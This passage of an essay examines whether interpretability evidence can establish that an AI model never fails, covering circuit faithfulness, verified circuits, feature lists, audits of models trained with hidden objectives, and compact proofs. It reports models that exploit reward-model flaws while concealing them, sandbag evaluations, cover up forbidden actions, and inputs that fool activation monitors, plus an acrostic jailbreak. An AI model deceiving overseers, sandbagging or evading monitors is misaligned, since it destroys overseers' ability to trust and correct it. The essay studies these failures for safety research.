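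One objection is that none of this is a different kind of evidence from test results. Researchers usually find a circuit by running the network on sample prompts, and then check it on more sample prompts. If the circuit matches the network on all of them, the result is a series of passed tests, which differ from other tests only in that they compare the network with a part of itself instead of a list of acceptable answers. By the rule of three, 100 matches in a row are consistent with a mismatch on up to about 3% of similar prompts, and they put no limit on the mismatch rate for dissimilar ones.

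The objection applies to only some of what researchers can learn from inside a network. From the definitions of v2 and v3 in the toy network, they can tell that the two agree on every input, but from activations alone they can tell only that the two agreed on the inputs tried. In a large language model, almost everything researchers say about circuits rests on sampled inputs, because there are too many weights to read directly. How damaging the objection is therefore depends on how well circuits that pass tests on sampled inputs hold up under closer examination.

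### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual checks single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a single network, most of them incompatible with one another.

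They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each might run. They tested these places with interventions, changing a value inside the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checking whether both outputs changed in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions alone did not show which algorithm the network was using.

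The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which may be a hopeful sign for language models, since they use the same parts for many tasks. But in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

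It may not always matter which explanation is right. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, if all the candidate explanations of the assistant implied that it keeps the key on every message in D, its owner would not need to know which was right. But if the explanations agree on the tested messages and disagree elsewhere, the evidence of mechanism leaves the universal claim as uncertain as the tests did.

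### Scores that depend on how one measures

A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit matches the full network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much this score depends on the details of the measurement. Their main case was a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary". Roughly, some parts of the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce the attention that later parts give to "John", and the last parts copy the remaining name.

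The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name to the wrong one. If the full model's scores for the two names differ by 3 points and the circuit's differ by 2.6, the circuit recovers 87% of the difference, which is the figure its discoverers reported. Miller and colleagues recalculated it after changing details that seem minor, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to use average activations or those from another prompt. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different combination.

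These choices can even affect which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network built to run a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the symbols in the input, which are the same for every input. Patching in an activation from another input leaves this information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zero destroys it, so the connection appears essential. Both results are valid, because patching tests only whether the network needs information that varies between inputs, while zeroing tests whether it needs any information the connection carries.

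Scores also varied widely from one prompt to the next. A circuit could average 87% by scoring 87% on every prompt, or by scoring 0% on half and 174% on the rest. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores can at least be used to pick the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size by counting how often each gave the full model's answer on held-out prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the one with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure did worse on those prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

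Geng and colleagues trace part of the problem to ablation. When researchers replace the signals from outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive inputs that they might never get in normal operation. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacements. In 100 selected cases where the score had led to the wrong choice, restoring some of the original signals led to the right one in 96. For one task, replacing signals with zeros instead of activations from other prompts raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, though this was among circuits that they had made by editing a known one. The standard they judge the scores against also relies on replacing signals from outside the circuit, so it can show that the scores are inconsistent, but not which circuit the undisturbed model uses.

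### Looking for the worst case

A universal claim depends on the inputs where a circuit does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these inputs in three published circuits, including the one that predicts "Mary". For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, making a million pairs. They used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

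| What the circuit does | Average divergence | Worst divergence found |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts who receives an object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Predicts the next item in a description of a computer function | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Predicts a year later than the one given | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The first circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a necklace or a kiss. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only for these sentences. If so, one of the most closely studied circuits in any language model has a hidden exception of the kind that worried Beebee's readers, and it occurs on a harmless prompt from the task the circuit was supposed to explain. Their test was demanding because paired prompts could differ in the object and the place, whereas paired prompts in the dataset they drew on differed only in the names.

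The years circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's, so not every circuit fails under this method.

Searching for bad cases is better than averaging, but it still relies on samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the divergence for 99% of inputs, with 95% confidence. No number of samples gives such a limit for the last 1%. Their prompts for the first circuit also mentioned only eight objects, and they ask what might happen on a more unusual prompt, such as one where Mary has secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

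### Circuits certified over whole regions

Hadad and colleagues avoid sampling by using a verifier, a program that proves facts about a neural network for every input in a region at once. The verifier calculates limits on the values that each unit can take for any input in the region, and divides the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose.

The toy network shows why a whole region of inputs matters. Hadad and colleagues note that one can build XOR from ordinary network units that output the absolute difference between two numbers. This equals XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network also accepts numbers in between. Suppose x1 is 0.5 and x2 is 1, and the network combines its six parts in order. Then v1 is 1, v6 is 0, and the other four are 0.5. The running result goes from 1 to 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and finally 0. The circuit made of v1 alone matches the network on all four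 original inputs, but here it outputs 1 instead of 0.

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it stays close to the full network throughout a region Z. Let f(z) be the network's output on input z, and let c(z) be the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit is fixed at chosen values. The circuit is input-robust if

|c(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the largest difference that the researchers will tolerate. In their experiments, Z consists of all the images that one can make by changing each input value of a few sample images by at most a small amount, ε.

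Verifiers normally examine one network, but this definition compares two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a paired encoding, which they call "siamese":

1. They make a copy of the circuit, with everything outside it fixed.
2. They connect the copy and the full network to the same input, so that the two form one larger network.
3. They ask the verifier whether any input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

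The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tests removing one part at a time. A part stays out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still input-robust. A comparison run used the same procedure but checked each removal only on the sample images. The verifier then checked whether the resulting circuits were robust.

| Images | Parts in the network | Robust circuits, checked on samples | Robust circuits, checked by the verifier | Average time with the verifier |
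|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The 100% figure is expected because the procedure rejects any removal it cannot certify. More strikingly, most of the other circuits matched the network on the sample images but failed on images that a person could hardly tell apart from them. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons for the digits instead of 13.

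A certified circuit comes with a proof that the parts of the network outside it make a difference of at most δ on any input in the region Z. This answers, within Z, the objection that evidence of mechanism is only more testing, and it supports a version of the premise that nothing else in the system overrides M. The proof does not rule out other circuits that work equally well, but a claim about outputs does not require that. If the circuit's score for refusing were more than δ above the level needed for refusal on every input in Z, the full network would also refuse on every input in Z.

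But the regions are very small. Each one surrounds three sample images, so a certificate doesn't cover a fourth image that looks different. When Hadad and colleagues enlarged the regions for the digits by raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to about 29 of the network's 31 neurons, which is hardly simpler than the whole network. It is also unclear what the right region would be for text. Changing every number in an image slightly gives another image, but a small region around one message may contain no other message, and D contains messages that have almost nothing in common.

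The networks tested are also small. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large language models have billions. Exact verification time can grow exponentially with network size, and the verifier sometimes timed out even on these small networks. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but for now it cannot certify a circuit in a network anywhere near the size of the assistant.

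## Showing that no harmful mechanism is present

Nobody can yet certify a circuit in a network as large as the assistant's, so the assistant's owner needs some other reason to believe premise 4, that nothing else in the system overrides the protective mechanism M on any message in D. A harmful mechanism is anything that would override M. Even a mechanism that looks innocent can be harmful. For example, the mechanism that continues any document a user pastes in would be harmful if it would continue some document by writing out the key.

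Researchers can show that a harmful mechanism exists by finding one, but to show that none exists, they must look everywhere one could be and be sure that they would recognise it. Studying mechanism M more closely does little to help, because another mechanism may still counteract it. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* makes this point about treatments.

### Excluding one chain or all of them

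Jerkert (2021), in *Philosophical Aspects of Evidence and Methodology in Medicine*, argues that evidence-based medicine has neglected "negative mechanistic reasoning", and distinguishes three main types. Two are arguments that no chain of causes connects a treatment to its supposed benefit. The third is an argument that a chain exists but leads to harm. This third type has an obvious positive counterpart, an argument that the treatment does good. According to Jerkert, the first two have no counterparts that are of much interest as evidence. This is plausible, because a proposed chain fails if any link is impossible, so showing that one link is possible does little to support it.

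It can be easy to argue against a mechanism that someone has already described. D-limonene causes tumours in male rats through a mechanism that requires a protein humans lack. This rules out that mechanism in humans, but not other mechanisms.

Some negative arguments exclude many mechanisms at once. The maker of a typical homeopathic remedy dilutes a substance 100-fold, 30 times in a row, which comes to one part in 10^60. Even if the maker starts with a full mole of the substance (about 6 × 10^23 molecules), the chance that an equal amount of the final liquid contains even one of them is below one in 10^36. This excludes every mechanism that needs a molecule of the substance, including those that nobody has thought of. A homeopath can still propose that the water keeps some trace of the substance, but that proposal conflicts with established physics.

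The same kind of argument works for the circuit with no wires from its last 90 bits, but not for the assistant, because almost every part of a language model can affect almost every later part. The owner could create a constraint by having a separate program open the database, so that the model never receives the key and no mechanism inside it could reveal the key. This is probably the best option for anyone with such a key, but it works only for secrets that the model doesn't need. A developer who wants a model never to help build a weapon cannot easily remove the chemistry knowledge that makes the model useful to chemists, and so has to search for harmful mechanisms instead.

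### The category with one member

IARC once had a category, Group 4, for agents that are "probably not carcinogenic to humans". According to GreenFacts' *IARC classification*, IARC could place an agent there if the evidence suggested a lack of carcinogenicity in both humans and animals. It could also include an agent with inadequate human evidence if the animal evidence suggested a lack of carcinogenicity and a broad range of other data strongly and consistently supported that conclusion.

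Only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon, was ever placed in IARC's Group 4, for agents that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately* (2019) counted 499 agents in Group 3, which holds those IARC cannot classify, and proposed moving about a quarter of them, roughly 125, to Group 4.

IARC, by contrast, merged Group 4 into Group 3, as its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) had recommended. The advisory group, whose 21 members included Williamson, gave two reasons. First, IARC reviews an agent only if there is already some evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer, so some data almost always point to a hazard. Second, to conclude definitively from human studies that an agent is harmless, one would need assurances that the studies had captured every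 susceptible population, every circumstance of exposure and every type of cancer. The group considered such assurances "nearly impossible to obtain".

The two positions differ less than they appear to. The group still encouraged future panels, when the evidence warrants it, to write that an agent is probably not carcinogenic. So the evidence might support the absence of a hazard for 125 chemicals without establishing it for any of them.

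Both of IARC's reasons also apply to AI. Large language models learn from text with many examples of theft, fraud and deceit, so a search inside one will nearly always find something suspicious. The owner of the key would also need assurances about every kind of message, every setting and every way of revealing the key, including writing it backwards.

Looking for mechanisms has the same problem. The advisory group expected IARC's list of ten characteristics of known carcinogens to change as scientists learn more. A chemical that shows none of the ten might still cause cancer in a way that isn't on the list.

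### Listing every feature

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to search a neural network completely, which they called enumerative safety. They hoped that researchers could one day identify all of a network's features and check them one by one, and could then say that the network contains no circuits of certain kinds. Chris Olah, one of the co-authors, returned to the idea in a 2023 essay on the long-term aims of interpretability.

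This approach is attractive for the same reason as the reconstructed argument. D contains at least 10^5000 messages, but a network might have only millions or billions of features. If those features produce every behaviour, a claim about all of them could support a claim about all messages.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a model that represents the world will also represent the bad behaviour in it, so researchers should expect to find features for deception. They suggested a subtler claim, that these features take no part in certain circuits. This is more realistic, but supporting it requires knowing how the features connect as well as what they are.

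Using a list of features to claim that a network is safe means assuming that the list is complete, that its labels are correct, and that features which are harmless individually do no harm in combination. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes stages of reverse engineering that correspond roughly to these assumptions: divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. The paper contrasts this with starting from a human concept, such as deception, and looking for the parts that correspond to it. Such a search is quicker, but it can find only what somebody thought to look for, so an empty result does not rule out other kinds of harmful mechanism.

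Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". Anyone who understood the assistant this well could settle the universal claim. But Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the field still had much work to do, and that the methods for dividing networks into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations.

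### What the lists leave out

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The features left up to 35% of the variation in the studied activations unexplained. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Templeton and colleagues estimated that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens of training text, researchers may need about a billion features before one of them represents it. A list of features is therefore most likely to omit rare concepts. This is a problem for universal claims, which are most likely to fail because of something rare, such as an unusual phrase that sets off a hidden behaviour.

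The unexplained remainder also affects what a network does. OpenAI researchers extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in the same year. When they replaced some of the model's activations with a reconstruction made from those features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features evidently left out something that contributes a lot to the model's predictions, though most of what it contributes is presumably harmless.

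In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a gap that bears more directly on safety. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple probe that read the model's raw activations was almost always right, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes that read a small number of sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse on these new kinds. The activations contained information about harmful intent that the features captured poorly. As a result, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

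Even the number of missing features is hard to estimate. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, the lists had about 131,000 features each but shared only 30% of them. Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by marking one catch and seeing what fraction of a second catch is marked. The same calculation here gives 131,000 / 0.3, or about 440,000 features in total. This is probably too low, because rarely active features are harder to find. The method also assumes that there is a fixed population to count. The lists may differ because the activations can be divided up in many equally good ways, in which case no list could be complete.

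In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

### Wrong labels and harmless parts

Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to know what each one does. They usually infer this from the inputs that activate it most strongly. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues checked labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of an older model. Even the labels GPT-4 expressed the most confidence in were often wrong about when the neuron was active.

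A label can also be generally right but wrong about a few cases. David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to represent words beginning with a certain letter but stayed inactive for particular words, because a feature for the specific word represented the first letter instead. For example, a feature labelled "words beginning with S" might be inactive on "short". In the assistant, a feature labelled "requests for the key" might likewise be inactive on one wording of the request, and a researcher who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the detector covers every request.

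A label that is accurate on ordinary inputs may be useless when somebody is trying to make it fail. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that watch a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They found inputs that drew harmful replies more than 90% of the time, while the monitors detected almost none of those replies. When they retrained a monitor on the inputs that had fooled it, they found new inputs that fooled it again, and they repeated this more than 70 times. The same behaviour can evidently arise from many different patterns of activity.

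A feature may also do something nobody has a name for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and someone looking for the method taught in schools would not have found it.

The assumption about combinations may be the hardest to defend. A list of 34 million features contains about 580 trillion pairs. Checking them at a million pairs a second would take 18 years, and a harmful combination might involve more than two features.

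Anthropic's researchers described a real example in 2025, while tracing how a prompt got round the safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the initial letters of a phrase and asked the model to decode the word and act on it. The parts of the model that assembled the letters did not activate the parts that represent the danger, so the model began to answer. It then continued for a sentence before refusing, partly because other parts promote finishing a grammatical sentence. An inspector could have correctly judged each part involved, such as those for spelling and grammar, to be harmless in itself, but would have been wrong to conclude from this that the model was safe.

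Researchers can look for combinations of parts by switching parts off, but the rest of the network sometimes compensates. In a 2023 experiment on a model with seven billion parameters, Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off layers that contributed to recalling a fact. Later layers typically restored about 70% of the effect. If other parts compensate for a harmful mechanism in this way, switching it off changes little, and researchers may conclude that it does not matter.

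### What an empty search is worth

An incomplete search that finds no harmful mechanism is still some evidence that none is present, just as a clear medical scan is some evidence that a patient has no tumour, even though scans miss some. IARC uses the term "informativeness" for a study's ability to show whether an agent is associated with cancer. A study that finds no association is weak evidence of safety if it had too few participants or ended before tumours could develop.

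Let s be the probability that a search finds a harmful mechanism if one is present, and suppose that the search never raises a false alarm. If the system is sound, the search certainly comes back empty. If the system contains a harmful mechanism, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' theorem, an empty search therefore multiplies the odds that no harmful mechanism is present by

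1 / (1 − s).

| Chance of finding a harmful mechanism (s) | Factor | Probability of absence, starting from 0.50 | Probability of absence, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 0.011 |
| 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.017 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The owner of the key wanted a probability of at least 0.99. Starting from even odds, that requires a search that misses only one harmful mechanism in a hundred. A search that finds nine out of ten falls well short.

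Real searches raise false alarms. If a search raises one with probability f when nothing is wrong, an empty result multiplies the odds by (1 − f) / (1 − s) instead. For s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the factor falls from 10 to 7. The indirect effect is probably larger, because researchers dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real harmful mechanism, which lowers s. A search that wrongly flags one feature in 10,000 would flag 3,400 in a list of 34 million, and researchers would have to dismiss nearly all of them.

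Repeating the search helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Two independent searches with s = 0.42 that find nothing multiply the odds that no harmful mechanism is present by almost 3. But if 10% of harmful mechanisms are undetectable with any current tool, at least 10% of faulty systems will pass every search, however many researchers run, so the factor cannot exceed 10.

This limit also affects whether anyone can establish that no harmful mechanism is present. A claim is established only if later evidence is unlikely to overturn it. In a field that gets new tools every year, finding nothing with this year's tools falls far short of that standard.

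### Audits of models with planted objectives

To measure s, researchers need systems that they know to be faulty. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores replies during training. They trained it partly on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a supposed tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal that it was exploiting these flaws.

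Four teams who did not know the objective then had about three days to find it. Three teams could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed.

Three successes out of three are too few to show that s is close to 1. If each team had a probability s of succeeding, the chance that all three would succeed is s³, which is above 5% for any s above 0.37. With 95% confidence, we can say only that s is at least 0.37, which gives a factor of 1.6. The teams also studied the same model, so their results cover only one objective and may not hold for others. They found it by searching the training data and provoking odd behaviour as well as by examining features, so their success does not measure how much internal evidence contributes by itself.

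Later audits of the same model by AI agents succeeded less often. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. These agents were built on models that are now well out of date, so current agents may do much better.

AuditBench, released in 2026, covers more cases. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies. Several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Success also depended heavily on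 the training method. The agent found behaviours learned from documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations.

In the hardest of these exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A second team examined the models' behaviour and internals but could not reliably tell which ones did. Some of its methods also made honest models look suspicious, so f is not zero.

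### Planted and natural mechanisms

A value of s from these audits applies to planted mechanisms. The owner of the key needs to know how often researchers would find a mechanism that arose by accident, so using that value is another extrapolation.

There is evidence that planted mechanisms are unusually easy to find. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after narrow training of the kind researchers use to plant behaviours. The training left a trace in the model's activations, even on unrelated text, from which they could tell what the training had been about. Most of the trace disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the training data, and ordinary training is much closer to this mixture. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the training data also included documents that described the flaws. No such documents exist when a harmful mechanism arises by accident.

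In some ways, however, accidental mechanisms may be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers train many of these models to conceal the planted behaviour, whereas a mechanism that arose by accident may not be concealed. An accidental fault may also be broad, showing up in so many conversations that nobody needs to look inside the model to find it. But ordinary tests catch broad faults, so the faults that remain after 10,000 passed tests are mostly narrow, and for these the pessimistic considerations seem stronger.

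An empty search is weaker evidence of absence than it looks when some mechanisms are easy to find and others are hard. Suppose that half of natural mechanisms resemble planted ones, and that a search finds 90% of these but only 20% of the rest. On average s is 0.55, so an empty search multiplies the odds of absence by only 2.2. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the hard half, because the search would probably have found an easy case.

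If someone skilfully planted the flaw, there may be no remedy. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain planted flaws that no efficient search would find.

### How developers and evaluators use internal evidence

Developers now examine the internals of their models before release, and they have learned things they could not have learned from the models' replies. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview discussed rare incidents in which early versions of the model took steps they were not supposed to take and then covered them up. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these incidents, even when the written reasoning was ambiguous. This is good evidence that the cover-ups were not innocent mistakes.

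The researchers already had a suspicious transcript and looked inside the model to find out what was behind it, so their finding is evidence that something was present. Anthropic likewise ran the tool that translates later models' activity into sentences on flagged transcripts. To use these methods as evidence that concealment is absent, the company would need to know how often they miss it in transcripts that nothing has flagged.

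Neel Nanda, who led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He agreed that a deceptive model could behave well in every test, but rejected the common claim that only interpretability can therefore find deception reliably. Interpretability methods also make errors, and nobody can yet measure those errors well. Nanda expected no single method to give high confidence and recommended using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. The arithmetic supports this view, because a search with s = 0.5 that finds nothing halves the odds that a harmful mechanism is present. That is far too weak to support a safety claim, but it is well worth having if the search takes little effort.

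METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view of Anthropic's whole case that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was true. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk (that is, that s was high).

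METR agreed with the claim mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This is a negative argument, like the one from homeopathic dilution. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophe, no mechanism inside it will cause one, whether or not anyone has found all its mechanisms. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and it doesn't apply to the key, because revealing a short string of characters takes little ability.

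The remaining source of assurance would be training that reliably prevents harmful mechanisms from forming. Researchers could then consider such a mechanism very unlikely before they searched for one. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, the owner of the key has reason to doubt both that M operates on every message and that nothing overrides it.

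## Proofs and estimates derived from a model's mechanism

Even a careful search for harmful mechanisms can miss one. Some researchers instead try to calculate a network's behaviour from its parameters (weights), without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This can produce a proof, though so far only for very small networks, or an estimate, which gives only a probability but might one day work for large networks.

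### Proving how often a small network is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks from different random starting points to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs.

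The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with a single layer and one attention head. An attention head gives each item in the input a weight and mixes the items in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 50 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 40. The network then copies the number with the most weight. Another route runs from the last number in the input straight to the output, but it has little effect.

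To turn this explanation into a proof, they first proved that a certain calculation never returns a figure above a network's true accuracy, whatever its weights. They then ran the calculation on one network's weights, which gave a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is a rough measure of the proof's length.

The longest such proof runs the network on every input. The shortest gives a lower bound of zero without examining the network. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true but useless. Knowledge of the mechanism makes proofs of intermediate length possible. Because the head passes on a weighted mixture, Gross and colleagues could show that a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on more complicated ones. For the input 50, 12, 7, 31, the simple inputs include 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50,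 7, 7, 31. Each simple input keeps the largest number and the last number and has at most one other number. The researchers call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. No explanation covers everything in the network, so for the parts it leaves out, Gross and colleagues assume the values that would reduce accuracy most. Ordinary ablation, by contrast, may make the explanation look better than the network's real behaviour would justify.

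| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, but the accuracy it proves is 4.6 percentage points lower.

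The refinement in the last row reduces a common kind of overcounting. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 points to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and subtracts 3 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The two effects always cancel, but taking the worst case for each part separately subtracts 6 points that the network never loses. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other before taking the worst cases.

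Compact proofs save much more computation when there are more inputs. Networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers have about 10^36 possible inputs, and running them all would take about 2^148 operations. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### From average accuracy to every input

A guarantee about average accuracy does not rule out every failure. A network that is right on 99.92% of the four-number inputs is wrong on about 13,000 of them, so the universal claim that it always finds the largest number is false. Measuring the average by random testing also takes less computation. About eight failures in 10,000 random tests would show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8%, which is much higher than the figure the cubic proof gives.

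Gross and colleagues count an input as correct only if they have proved that the network gets it right. A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy therefore also identifies about 16 million inputs on which the network never fails, which random tests do not do. Anyone who needed a universal claim could restrict the network to those inputs. That would be easy for a network that takes lists of four numbers, but much harder for an assistant whose users can type anything.

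A later study came closer to a universal claim about a whole domain. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier research groups had explained such networks differently, in a dispute like the one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed, and tested their new explanation as follows:

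1. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
3. They calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. They counted an input as correct if the lead in step 2 was larger than the difference in step 3.

The idealised network treats all pairs alike, so a single run is enough to check step 2 for every pair. This is a determination rule of the kind Davies and Russell describe. For one network, the guarantee reached 100%, so that network gives the right answer for all 14,400 pairs.

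Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. With the new explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and the calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The bound was vacuous for roughly half the networks, and they found that many of these did not work as the explanation described.

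A mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee in this method, because the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. The guarantee also holds however many other explanations fit the same network, as with certified circuits. But Wu and colleagues point out that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have been more pessimistic than necessary in deriving it.

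### Why long chains of worst cases fail

The main obstacle to larger proofs is that approximation errors compound. A network calculates attention weights by multiplying several tables of numbers together. Gross and colleagues could replace each table with a close, simpler approximation, but assuming the worst combination of the small errors gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee vacuous.

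*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens from layer to layer. Let e(l) be the largest possible error after layer l, K the most by which a layer can magnify an error it receives, and d the new error that each layer adds. Then

e(l) ≤ K × e(l − 1) + d.

If K is 3 and d is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and about 295 after ten. In a real network many errors cancel or fade, but a proof can use that fact only if researchers can show why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation that a person could understand.

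The 2026 work tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes activity in many layers with a single list of features. In principle, one procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories and got useful bounds for individual layers, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

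Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of a neuron's input on average, so a proof that considered one feature at a time left out most of the input. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the share to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. This makes the approach more promising, but a guarantee for a large language model is still far off.

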